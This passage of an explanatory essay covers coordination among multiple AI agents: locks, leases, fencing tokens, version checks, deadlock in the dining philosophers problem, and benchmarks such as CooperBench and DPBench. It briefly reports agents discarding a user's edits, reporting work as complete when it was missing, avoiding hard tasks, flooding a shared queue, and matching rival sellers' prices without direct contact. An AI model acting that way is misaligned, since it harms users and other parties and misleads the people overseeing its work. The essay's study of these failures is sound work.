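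In the shop example, suppose the unknown edit to `invoice.py` rounds the tax on each line of an invoice. If the agent's task is to correct one country's tax rate, it can do that and leave the rounding alone, no matter who added it. But if its task is to fix a reported bug by rounding only once, on the total, the edit conflicts with the task.

**Preserving** the edit takes the least effort, and it is right whenever the edit is compatible with the agent's own work. When it isn't, preserving it leaves an error in place, as in most of the failures Tan and colleagues examined. Somebody can still find and correct that error later, whereas deleted work may be unrecoverable. An agent that preserves a doubtful edit should therefore mention it in its final report. The argument for preserving is weaker if the code is deployed before anyone reads the report.

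**Reconciling** means changing the code so that it completes the task and still does what the edit was for. The agent has to reread the affected files, work out the edit's purpose and test both behaviours. The existing tests probably do not cover the edit, so the agent should write one that does before changing anything. A test of the collaborator's method would have exposed the damage in the Django scenario. The agent may misread the edit's purpose. If it tries to reconcile behaviours that are incompatible, it will end up keeping one and dropping the other without telling anyone.

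**Asking** suits a real conflict, because the decision then depends on whose wishes count. By the act, hold or ask rule, a question is worth asking when the edit may be valuable and hard to restore. The answer can still be wrong, because a user may be mistaken about an edit or not know what another agent did. A user can also easily say yes to "May I revert these changes?" without thinking, so it is better for the agent to show the lines, explain what they do and point out which requirement they violate.

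Whatever the agent chooses to do, it can first save the changes it did not make in a separate file. Tan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 typically reverted the user's edit with `git checkout` or `git stash` and then rewrote the code. The benchmark treats the two commands alike, but `git stash` keeps a copy of what it removes, while `git checkout` can permanently discard uncommitted edits. Both commands take the changes out of the folder, so neither is safe while another agent is using the files.

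Protecting valid edits and challenging wrong ones may depend on the same skill. Three models appear in both benchmarks and rank in the same order in each. Kimi K2.6 kept the largest share of its successes after a change, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. GPT 5.5, which OpenAI had trained to protect users' work, also lost the least when the user's edits were wrong. The evidence is thin, with only three models and one further case, but it gives no sign that an agent trained to respect other people's edits will stop questioning them.

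Asking about an edit is hardest when another agent made it, because an uncommitted change does not record its author, so the agent that finds it does not know whom to ask. Separate working copies and locks make such encounters rarer, as long as every agent uses them.

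## Claiming work in a shared codebase

Agents would find fewer unexplained edits if each recorded its planned changes before making them. Programmers developed ways of doing this long before language models, because ordinary programs also overwrite each other's data. Suppose agents A and B both open a shop's file of tax rates. A corrects the French rate and saves the file. B then corrects the Spanish rate in its old copy and saves that over A's version. This erases A's correction, and neither agent sees an error message. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, calls this a lost update.

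### Locks, leases, version checks and separate copies

A *lock* is a claim that only one agent can hold at a time. Before opening the file, A requests the lock on the tax rates from the program that manages locks. If the lock is free, the program records that A has it. When B requests the same lock, the request fails, and B has to wait or do something else. A reads the file, changes it, saves it and releases the lock, and B then starts from the corrected version. The program must check that the lock is free and record its new holder in a single step, or two agents could both find it free and take it.

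An agent can respect a lock without knowing who holds it. Identity matters if the holder crashes without releasing the lock, because a waiting agent can't tell a crashed holder from a slow one and may have nobody to ask. If the lock is a lease, which the holder has to keep renewing while it works, the waiting agent can wait for it to expire.

A *version check* lets agents edit a file without claiming it. Suppose A and B both read version 7 of the file. A saves its change and states that it started from version 7, so the store, the program that keeps the file, accepts the change and numbers the result 8. When B tries to save a change that also started from version 7, the store refuses because the current version is 8. B has to read the file again, redo its change and try to save again. The store compares only the version numbers, so the check works no matter who made either change. Some systems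 for sharing drone flight plans use the same principle.

Version checks work best when little time passes between reading and saving. If other agents change a record at random times, at an average rate *r*, the chance that it is unchanged after time *t* is e^(−*rt*). If 19 other agents each update a status file every ten minutes on average, an agent that saves five seconds after reading succeeds 85% of the time, while one that takes two minutes succeeds about 2% of the time.

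Each agent can also work in a *separate working copy* of the whole repository. In Git, this can be a clone, which has its own history, or a worktree, which is an extra folder attached to an existing history. To merge two copies, Git compares both with the last version they had in common. It keeps every change that only one side made and reports a conflict where both sides changed the same lines in different ways.

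| Mechanism | Record that must be current | When identity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Whether someone holds the resource | When the holder disappears |
| Lease | Whether someone holds it, and until when | Rarely, because an abandoned claim expires |
| Version check | The number of the latest version | Not for the check itself |
| Separate copy | The latest merged version | When changes conflict and someone has to choose |

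Locks and leases are often only advisory, so an agent can ignore them and write to the file anyway. The store can enforce a version check without the agents' cooperation if every write has to pass through it. This helps when agents can't identify one another, because an agent can't persuade another to respect its claim if it doesn't know the other exists.

### A lease that expires during the work

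An agent can break the rules of a lease without knowing it. Suppose leases last 60 seconds and A stalls while holding one:

| Time | Event | Highest token the store has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A receives a lease with token 33, shows the store the token and reads the file | 33 |
| 10 s | A stalls | 33 |
| 60 s | A's lease expires | 33 |
| 65 s | B receives a lease with token 34, shows the store the token and reads the file | 34 |
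| 80 s | B saves its change | 34 |
| 90 s | A resumes and tries to save with token 33, and the store refuses | 34 |

Without the numbers, A's late write would have destroyed B's change. Checking the clock before saving would not reliably prevent this, because A might stall again between the check and the save. Kleppmann points out that a program can corrupt data this way even if the lock service works perfectly.

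The numbers in the table are *fencing tokens*, which the programming reference page *Fencing Tokens* credits to Kleppmann. The lock service gives each new holder a higher number than any before. The store records the highest number it has processed and rejects any write with a lower one. This check doesn't depend on who A and B are or why A was late.

B needs to show its token early. If the store first received token 34 when B saved at 80 seconds, and A resumed at 70, the store would accept A's write. B would then overwrite A's write with a change based on the older version B had read. In an example from the documentation of Hazelcast, a data-storage product, each client prevents this by passing its token to the store after acquiring the lock. A version check would also catch the error.

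Coding agents can stall for much longer than 60 seconds. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that Claude can't tell time and will spend hours running tests if left alone. Such an agent can't be relied on to renew a lease, so the program that runs it should do it. But if the program renews the lease for as long as it is running, an agent that keeps repeating the same steps without making progress can keep its claim indefinitely.

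Fencing also protects only what passes through the store. An ordinary file system doesn't check tokens, and the store can't take back an email that A sent without detecting that its lease had ended.

### How locks fared with coding agents

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, an account of running hundreds of agents on one project. Lin writes that the agents at first had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, where each claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from taking the same task, but agents held it too long or failed to release it. Some crashed while holding it, tried to acquire it when they already had it, or changed the file without it.

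Twenty agents sharing a lock slowed to the throughput of two or three. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later account by Lin, puts the figure at one to three and adds that more prompting didn't help. If each task needs the lock for a share *h* of its working time, the group can never do more than 1/*h* agents' worth of work, however many agents it has. A throughput of two or three would mean that agents held the lock for a third to a half of their time on each task, even though reading and updating a status file should take seconds.

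Cursor then replaced the lock with a version check, which can stop agents from overwriting each other's claims. This was simpler and more robust, and agents spent less time waiting, but they remained confused. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, which a version check can't prevent.

Dividing the agents into planners and workers solved most of the problems. In the final design, planners split the project into tasks and can hand parts of the project to subplanners. Each worker completes a task on its own copy of the repository and writes a report, which the system passes to the planner that requested the task. Workers don't know about the rest of the system, and the planner doesn't know which worker has its task, or whether any worker has taken it. Agents can therefore work together while knowing almost nothing about one another, provided that something with authority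 over all of them has divided the work. Agents from different companies usually wouldn't have a common planner to do this.

Cursor also found that too much checking can halt the work. An agent that reviewed and merged everybody's changes became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, so Cursor removed it. When every commit had to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with each other's changes. Cursor now accepts a small, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests a final repair pass before release. During a week-long run, the system reached about 1,000 commits per hour while building an experimental web browser that Cursor did not intend for outside use. Cursor changed models and prompts along the way, so we can't tell from its account how much the division of roles contributed.

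Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had more success with locks. In a project published in February 2026, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine code. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Each agent had its own clone of the codebase. To claim a task, it wrote a text file named after the task into a folder called `current_tasks`, and it removed the file after merging its work. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the later one to choose another. This lock relies on a version check: Git normally rejects changes from a copy that lacks the latest commits, so the later agent has to fetch the earlier claim before it can publish its own. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini reports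 that the agents could resolve them.

The locks probably worked better here because each task had its own. An agent that forgot to remove its lock file blocked only one task, while at Cursor it could block every agent. The two projects also used different models, so other explanations are possible.

Carlini's locks stopped helping when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, because it was a single large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. To let the agents divide the work, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, for a random selection of most of the kernel's files and the new compiler for the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files.

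Commercial tools now offer shared task lists as well. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, describes agent teams whose members claim tasks from a shared list and message each other. Claude Almanac's *Agent Teams*, a third-party guide, explains that file locking prevents two members from claiming the same task, and that no member can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. But members with different tasks can still edit the same file. Anthropic warns that agent teams do not give their members separate worktrees, and advises users to assign each member a different set of files. For edits to the same file, it recommends using a single session or subagents, which report to a main agent.

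### Recording what is finished

Locks also don't prevent an agent from repeating work that another has already completed. Once the first agent releases its lock, the task looks free again unless someone has marked it as done. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured the effect with grite, a tool he built that stores claims and task records inside Git. He ran simulated agents under three conditions. These are the averages for 32 agents:

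| Condition | Completions that repeated finished work | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Locks alone removed two thirds of the conflicting edits but only a small part of the repeated work. The zero in the last row depends on the design of Sarkar's agents, which were simple programs with a rule to skip any task marked as finished. Cursor's agents sometimes ignored the rules of their shared file, so real agents would probably repeat some work even with a good record. Sarkar has not yet measured what happens when some agents ignore the claims.

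The record itself can also lose updates. Sarkar had two agents each add a label to the same task. A tracker that saved the whole task as one record kept only one label, while grite stored the two additions as separate events and kept both. If agents record their claims in one ordinary file, a claim can disappear in the same way, and the resource will look free while somebody is using it.

### Partners who still failed to coordinate

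Not knowing who the other agents are is only part of the problem. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of coding agents under conditions that favored cooperation. Each agent knew that it had exactly one partner, that the partner was building another feature for the same software, and that the researchers would merge and test their work together. The two agents could message each other at any time.

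The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each agent saw only the description of its own feature and worked in its own copy of the code, without access to its partner's. The researchers had written a joint solution for every set of features, so the features were compatible, but the separate reference solutions conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks. A pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features. If Git couldn't merge the code, a small language model tried to resolve trivial conflicts, so that formatting differences wouldn't count as failures of cooperation.

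When a single agent built both features, GPT-5 succeeded in 315 tasks, compared with 183 in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 307 alone and 168 in pairs. Khatua and colleagues put the average loss at 30% in their summary, but at 41% in a calculation that adjusts for task difficulty. The raw total for all five models fell 46%, from 1,039 to 558. In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature that had to work, some of that fall would be expected even without worse coordination.

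Agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate. This significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models, but no model succeeded significantly more often. The messages were mostly about who would edit which lines, which can prevent a merge conflict without making the two features work together.

In one task, the two agents each had to add an option to the same function of Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One agent correctly stated that its option, which controls whether capital letters matter, should be off by default. The other later said it was on by default, and neither noticed the contradiction.

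The researchers examined 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% failed because of poor communication, such as an unanswered question.

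Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents may disregard their partners' reports because of their training. Developers train models to look for evidence and resist claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. In CooperBench, an agent could not see its partner's copy of the code, so it had to trust the partner's reports or ignore them. If this hypothesis about training is correct, letting agents see each other's work should help more than urging them to trust each other. The benchmark may exaggerate the difficulty of checking a partner's reports, because in ordinary Git use an agent can publish unfinished work for its partner to inspect.

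Successful pairs made more specific agreements. Some divided the files or line ranges between them, some assigned roles that both agents confirmed, and others chose between fully described alternatives. Pairs that avoided merge conflicts mentioned an average of 32.6 line numbers per run, compared with 22.5 for pairs that did not. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% otherwise.

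The researchers recommend that agents make commitments a partner can check. A message like "I'll handle the caching" is too vague for that. If an agent pastes in the first line of its new function, including the names and default values of the inputs, the partner can compare it with its own code. The agent can also send its exact changes when it reports that the work is complete.

Pairs of agents that asked relatively more questions had more conflicts. Khatua and colleagues see questions as a symptom of trouble rather than a cause, because agents already struggling ask more of them. This suggests that an agent should announce its plan before it gets into difficulty, especially if its partner may not reply.

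### Collisions that a merge does not find

Even when agents divide files perfectly, their changes can still be incompatible. One CooperBench pair was working on code that edits files. Agent A renamed the function `edit_file` to `edit_files`, changed it to handle several files at once, and told agent B the new name. B replied that it would continue with the `edit_file` it could see in its own copy, then wrote code that expected a single file name. In the merged program, that code received a list of names and passed the whole list to a text editor as if it were one name. The editor reported that no such file existed.

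This collision began when A changed the function's *interface*, the name and inputs that other code must use to call it. B's copy still had the old interface, so B could not detect the problem there. If the agents had shared a folder, B's tests might have failed within minutes, while A was still working on the change. But they might also have failed every time A saved something half-finished. Separate copies prevent these interruptions, but the agents discover real incompatibilities later, when both may have written a lot of code that depends on their assumptions.

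Locks and version checks also miss such collisions if they cover only the file an agent is writing. If B writes in one file but relies on the function in another, a change to the function leaves the version number of B's file current, so the check passes. The check has to include every file B relied on. Checking the whole repository would do that, but in a busy project the check would nearly always fail. At Cursor's peak rate of 1,000 commits per hour, about 167 commits would arrive while an agent worked for ten minutes, most of them irrelevant to its task.

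The usual remedy is to merge often and run both agents' tests on the combined code. A can also keep the old function for a while and have it pass its single file name to the new one, so that B's code still works even if A doesn't know B exists. If A can't find out who depends on its code, this is safer than an announcement that may not reach the right agents.

### Swarms that merged their work by sharing little of it

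Anthropic's swarm experiments of August 2026 show how newer models handle these problems in larger groups. Each swarm of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a repository and a forum. Anthropic counted how many pull requests (proposals to add an agent's changes to the main version) the agents had merged by the end.

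Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files and often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. In swarms of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both groups merged few of them. The share they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew. Agents running Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests.

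Anthropic also measured code sharing, or how much agents worked on the same files. For each file an agent worked on, the measure takes the proportion written by other agents, then averages these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger part. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another of equal length, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. If it wrote half of each, its score is 0.5.

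Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had low scores because the typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files. These models avoided conflict mainly because they hardly worked together. Sonnet 5 was the only model with both relatively high code sharing and a high rate of merged changes.

Keeping to one's own files is sensible, and the Claude Code documentation recommends it for teams. But a high merge rate is weak evidence that the parts fit together. All the swarms, including Sonnet 5's, produced poor games that ran too fast for people and had interfaces Anthropic calls inscrutable. Sonnet 5's agents could share files, but they did not design good games together.

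Anthropic also tried giving the swarms set roles, or a chief executive to assign the work, but neither made much difference. This seems to contradict Cursor's experience. The results may differ because Anthropic changed only the instructions, whereas Cursor built the division of work into the system. Cursor's workers had no contact with each other and received tasks only from planners. Cursor's agents had also failed to follow instructions about locks, even though Lin's team kept rewriting the prompts.

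## Identical agents competing for the same resources

Locks can bring a whole group of agents to a halt if each needs two resources and holds one while it waits for the other. The standard example is the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. To eat, a philosopher needs both adjacent forks. Each philosopher can pick up only one fork at a time and can't take one that a neighbour is holding. A fork can stand for anything that only one agent can use at a time, such as a locked file or a test machine.

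Suppose the philosophers are five agents with the same rule: take the left fork, wait for the right one, eat, then put both down. If they all start together, each takes its left fork, which is also its neighbour's right fork, so no forks remain on the table. All five then wait forever for a neighbour to finish eating. They are in deadlock even though every agent has followed its rule and there are enough forks for two to eat at once.

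### Why a better rule does not help

Requiring each agent to put its left fork down if the right one is missing would keep the agents busier, but still none of them would eat. All five would pick up their left forks, find the right ones gone, put the left ones back and start over. Leases would not help either if they all expired at the same moment.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* that no rule can guarantee a meal when the agents are identical, have no names and are deterministic (the same situation always leads them to the same action). The proof also assumes that all agents and forks start in the same state, and that the agents affect each other only through the forks, with no coordinator or central record.

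For the proof, suppose the agents take one step each, in order around the table, and then begin another round. At the start of the first round, all five are in the same state and see the same things to their left and right. They therefore all take the same step, such as lifting the left fork, and end the round in the same state. Every later round preserves the symmetry in the same way. If one agent had both its forks at the end of a round, all five would have to, which would take ten forks, so no agent ever eats.

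Messages don't necessarily solve the problem, because identical agents in identical situations send identical messages. The agents can use a method that involves chance to choose a leader, which could then assign the forks. Angluin showed in 1980 that no deterministic method can choose a leader in an anonymous network, typically a ring, as *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) recounts.

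Lehmann and Rabin's proof relies on one particular timing that makes every rule fail, so agents with less regular timing may still succeed. *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks* (Miller, Pelc and Yadav, 2020) studies identical devices that can be told apart only by when they wake. Whether they can choose a leader depends on when each wakes and how they are connected. Agents on a real server rarely start at exactly the same moment, which probably prevents many deadlocks, but a scheduled job that launches 30 copies at midnight removes much of that protection.

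A designer can also drop one of the conditions. Herescu and Palamidessi, in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, list four well-known ways to do this:

| Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rank the forks, and have each agent take the higher-ranked of its two first | Labels on the forks |
| Colour the agents yellow and blue in turn; yellow agents take the left fork first, blue agents the right | Labels on the agents |
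| Let a central monitor hand out the forks | A coordinator |
| Make agents take a ticket before touching a fork, with one ticket fewer than there are agents | A shared box of tickets |

The ranking works because an agent that holds one fork can only be waiting for a lower-ranked one. A full circle of waiting agents is therefore impossible, because the ranks would have to keep falling around the table and still end where they began. The tickets work because four agents holding one fork each leave the fifth free.

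Labels are a simple form of identity. They must differ between agents that might collide, but they need not show whom an agent serves or whether it is friendly. Collision-avoidance equipment on aircraft, for example, can break ties by comparing the aircraft's addresses.

### How chance separates identical agents

Agents without labels can toss coins to decide which of them gets a resource, and they don't need to know anything about each other. Suppose two agents want the same resource, and in each round each agent tries to take it with probability 1/2. There are four equally likely outcomes: both try, neither tries, only the first tries, or only the second tries. Exactly one agent tries in two of the four, so a round succeeds half the time. The probability that all *k* rounds fail is (1/2)^*k*, which is less than 0.1% after ten rounds.

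With more agents, the best probability depends on how many there are. If *n* agents each try with probability *q*, exactly one tries with probability *nq*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1). This is highest when *q* is 1/*n*. With 30 agents, exactly one tries in about 37% of rounds if *q* is 1/30, but in only about one in 36 million rounds if *q* is 1/2. Agents therefore need at least a rough idea of how many others are present. An agent that doesn't know can start with a high probability and lower it after each collision.

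Lehmann and Rabin applied the same idea to the forks. In their method, a hungry agent tosses a coin to decide which fork to take first, waits until that fork is free, and takes it. If the other fork is free, the agent takes it too and eats. Otherwise it puts the first fork down and tosses again. They proved that some agent eventually eats with probability 1, even if an opponent who knows the result of every past toss decides which agent moves next.

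We can calculate a limit on how long "eventually" is likely to take if no agent has to wait more than one unit of time for its next step. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for PRISM, a program that analyses systems involving chance, cites a proof that somebody then eats within 13 units with probability at least 1/8. The same bound applies again after every 13 units in which nobody eats, so the chance that nobody has eaten after 455 units is below 1%. This is a worst-case bound, and agents would usually be much faster.

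The method has two limits. First, it guarantees that somebody eats, but an individual agent may still starve. Lehmann and Rabin gave a second method that prevents this by keeping track of which neighbour used a fork more recently. Second, their proofs assume that only two agents share each fork. Herescu and Palamidessi showed that if even one fork in the circle has a third user, a bad enough order of moves can stop everyone in the circle from eating under the first method. Most resources on a server will have more than two users, although such an order is unlikely to arise by accident. In Herescu and Palamidessi's solution, the agents give the forks random numbers, which gradually creates the ranking that was missing.

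### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, with every agent in a run using the same model. At each step, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it held or wait. It saw only its own state and the two forks next to it. The instructions described the problem and told the agents to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly.

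In one condition all agents decided at the same time, and in another they took turns and saw the results of earlier moves. The table gives the share of runs with five agents and no messages that ended in deadlock, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Runs per condition | Deciding at once | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
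| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random moves | 30 | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

When all agents decided at once, random moves led to fewer deadlocks than any of the models did. The intervals are too wide to tell whether GPT-5.2 was worse than chance, but the other four clearly were. Their reasoning seems to have made deadlocks more likely by leading every agent to the same move.

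A run with three GPT-5.2 agents shows how this happens. Both of each agent's forks were free, and all three agents reasoned that a consistent order would help. Each decided to take its right fork first, and the run ended in deadlock. Taking the right fork first resembles the sound remedy of ranking the forks, but it doesn't rank them, because every fork is on one agent's right and another's left. The agents couldn't rank the forks by number because their observations described the forks only as left and right.

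Letting the agents exchange one round of messages per step did not help. Gemini still reached deadlock in 86.7% of runs, and the deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 77% to 93% for Llama. Each message arrived one step late, after its sender had already moved, and the agents did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time. But when Gemini's agents exchanged three rounds of messages before each move, none of 20 runs ended in deadlock, and only one did with five rounds.

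Three rounds may have worked because the agents were not perfectly identical. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and the instructions gave each agent a name, so the agents' first messages could differ slightly. Further rounds gave them time to turn such a difference into a division of roles. Simply remembering the last three or five steps had no detectable effect, perhaps because all the agents remembered much the same events.

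Adding a short passage to Gemini's instructions also worked. The next table compares the changes, tested in 20 runs each, with the original instructions, tested in 30. A fairness score of 1 means that all agents ate equally often.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| A fixed order of grabbing | 0% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Irregular delays | 0% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
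| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The fixed order relied on numbered positions. Even-numbered agents took the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents took the left. At least two neighbours therefore reached first for the same fork, and the one that missed it held nothing while it waited. This meant the agents could never all be holding one fork and waiting for another. The fixed order produced the most meals but shared them least evenly. It also requires someone to number the agents, which gives each a kind of name, and agents from different companies on one server may have nobody to do that.

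The instruction to delay told agents not to grab the forks every time both were free, and to wait for a turn or two sometimes, especially early on. It did not refer to the agents' numbers, so strangers could follow it without any prior arrangement, but it produced the fewest meals of the four remedies. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to an asymmetric rule that disadvantaged one agent, but the instruction they print contains no such rule. Time lost to waiting seems a simpler explanation.

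The delays were also less random than a coin toss, since the agents decided for themselves when to wait. Copies of one model might all wait for one turn and then grab the same resource at once. A program can avoid this by drawing the delay from a random number generator, with a different starting value for each agent.

Deadlocks became rarer in larger groups, falling to 10% for Gemini and 17% for Llama when ten agents decided at once. This is because a table with more agents also has more forks, and a strict deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one. This doesn't make it safer to add agents that all compete for one disk.

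An early version of the paper treated the deadlocks as a limitation of the models. The later version attributes them to the protocol, the rules for when agents act and what they can know, because small changes to it removed nearly all of the deadlocks. This explanation is convincing for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Hasan and BusiReddyGari did not test the added instructions or the extra rounds on any other model. Even a result of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Newer models have since replaced all five and might use their names or a random number without being told. But the impossibility proof would still apply to them, however well they reasoned, if nothing made one copy act differently from another.

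### Agents that waited too long

When agents take turns, each can see what its neighbours have just done, which should make the problem easy. Three of the models had no deadlocks under this condition, but Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of its runs. In those runs, its agents waited on about 36% of their moves, compared with 11% for Gemini.

Most of the rest were failed attempts to take a fork. No agent held two forks, and none released the one it had. These runs mostly ended because time ran out, without the complete circle of waiting agents seen in the classic deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted them as deadlocks because the agents made no progress. Grok 4.1 showed a milder form of the same behaviour. The researchers suspect that both models tended to wait by default and that an instruction against waiting would probably help, but they did not test one.

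An agent that holds a fork while it waits still affects its neighbours, so it should first release whatever it safely can. It should also limit how long it waits. The instruction that worked for Gemini included such a limit, telling agents to act once they had waited a long time. Agents in large teams can fail in a way similar to waiting too long, by leaving a task to others.

### Identical choices outside the benchmark

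Agents also make the same choices when they have far more than four options. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of the 30 agents named their branch "mvp-game-loop", although they could have typed almost anything. Two of the 30 agents picked at random had at least a 35% chance of both having chosen this name. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", without any guidance on the subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another but still ran into similar failures on similar projects.

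A name that is already in use is a minor problem, because the second agent can add a number to it. Identical choices do more damage when agents compete for something scarce. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

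A few agents can produce such a flood. One program sending 30 requests a second would reach 2.4 million in about 22 hours, and ten would take little more than two hours. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the queue could have handled, so the figures don't show how many jobs the flood kept out.

The agents in the queue had a different problem from the philosophers, who need only take different forks. Asking more often probably improved an agent's chances only while the others did not do the same. Once they all did, none had an advantage, and the extra requests still added load. Random delays would spread the requests out, but an agent that ignored the delays could still gain an advantage. If the queue instead gave each agent a numbered place and ignored repeated requests, asking more often would not help. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but cautions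 that this depends on their instructions, their motives and the model's willingness to collaborate.

### Choosing the option that stands out

Being alike helps agents when they need to make the same choice. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) discusses a game with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

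The best choice depends on whether the players have shared labels for the levers. If both know which lever is number 1, they can both pull it and receive 1. Without labels, they cannot tell apart the nine levers with a reward of 1, so if each player picks one of them at random, they will match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They do best to choose the tenth lever, the only one both can recognise, and receive 0.9 every time.

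An agent that wants to leave a message for a stranger faces a similar choice. The stranger will find the message only if both think of the same place. One of a hundred similar log folders is a poor choice, even if it is more convenient, because nothing distinguishes it from the others. The project's only README file, which introduces the code to newcomers, is much better.

Agents trained separately don't automatically learn to choose this way. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left or right or by slowing down. Robots that have practised only with their own partners may settle on either side, so robots from separate training runs would crash half the time. A training method called other-play is meant to prevent this by randomly relabelling equivalent options during training, so that an agent can't rely on an arbitrary convention such as "always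 left".

Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play can still leave several equally good but incompatible plans. Suppose two players have two identical levers and play two rounds. In the first round they happen to pull the same one. In the second, they succeed if both repeat their choice or both switch, but fail if one repeats and the other switches. The researchers solved this by giving all players the same rule for breaking ties, and proved that the result is optimal for their version of the problem. They also pointed out that agents without a common history can't agree on an arbitrary rule in advance.

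Copies of one model may already have something close to such a rule, because their shared training makes them likely to think of the same options. The agents that chose "mvp-game-loop" would have done well if their task had been to pick the same name. But matching choices can harm outsiders. When Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers and removed every direct channel between them, the agents still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

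The advice to choose what stands out also assumes that both agents see the same situation, and that each knows the other does. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) questions this assumption with the example of rescue robots from different manufacturers, whose sensors give them different pictures of a disaster zone. If each player independently recognises the odd lever 80% of the time, both will choose it in only 64% of games, for an average reward of about 0.58. That is still far better than guessing among the other nine. In the paper's experiments, agents coordinated better if their training had included such differences. However, they needed to know in general how their views might differ, which is hard to arrange for strangers.

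## Agents of different users sharing a budget, a calendar or an order

Agents that have names and can exchange messages may still not know whose work matters most or which of them should decide. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this problem with agents that each handled a different user's request. The agents had no common goal, and their users shared one limited resource. Khatua and colleagues had already found that pairs of coding agents did worse than one agent given both tasks, but the agents in each pair were building the same piece of software.

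The researchers wrote 77 scenarios in four settings. In 25 of them, the users are researchers who share an overnight budget for running language models. In another 25, personal assistants arrange a shared food order, restaurant reservation or trip, and in 24, agents book urgent patients into a full clinic. These 74 make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. In the other three, programmers compete for time on the machines that test code before a release. The researchers tested five models, though not all of them in every setting: two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra), two from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and Qwen3.8-max.

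Each scenario compared three arrangements, usually in 20 episodes each. In one, a coordinator served all the users. The other two gave each user a separate agent, either in a silent team that could not send messages or in a talking team that could.

The agents had difficulty here because they did not know how much the other users' work mattered or who should decide what to drop, not because they could not identify one another. In the budget and clinic settings, agents that could talk to each other had a tool called `find_agents` that listed the others. In the budget setting, the tool also showed whom each agent worked for and which jobs it was running, and a log recorded who had cancelled which job.

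### A budget that nobody divided

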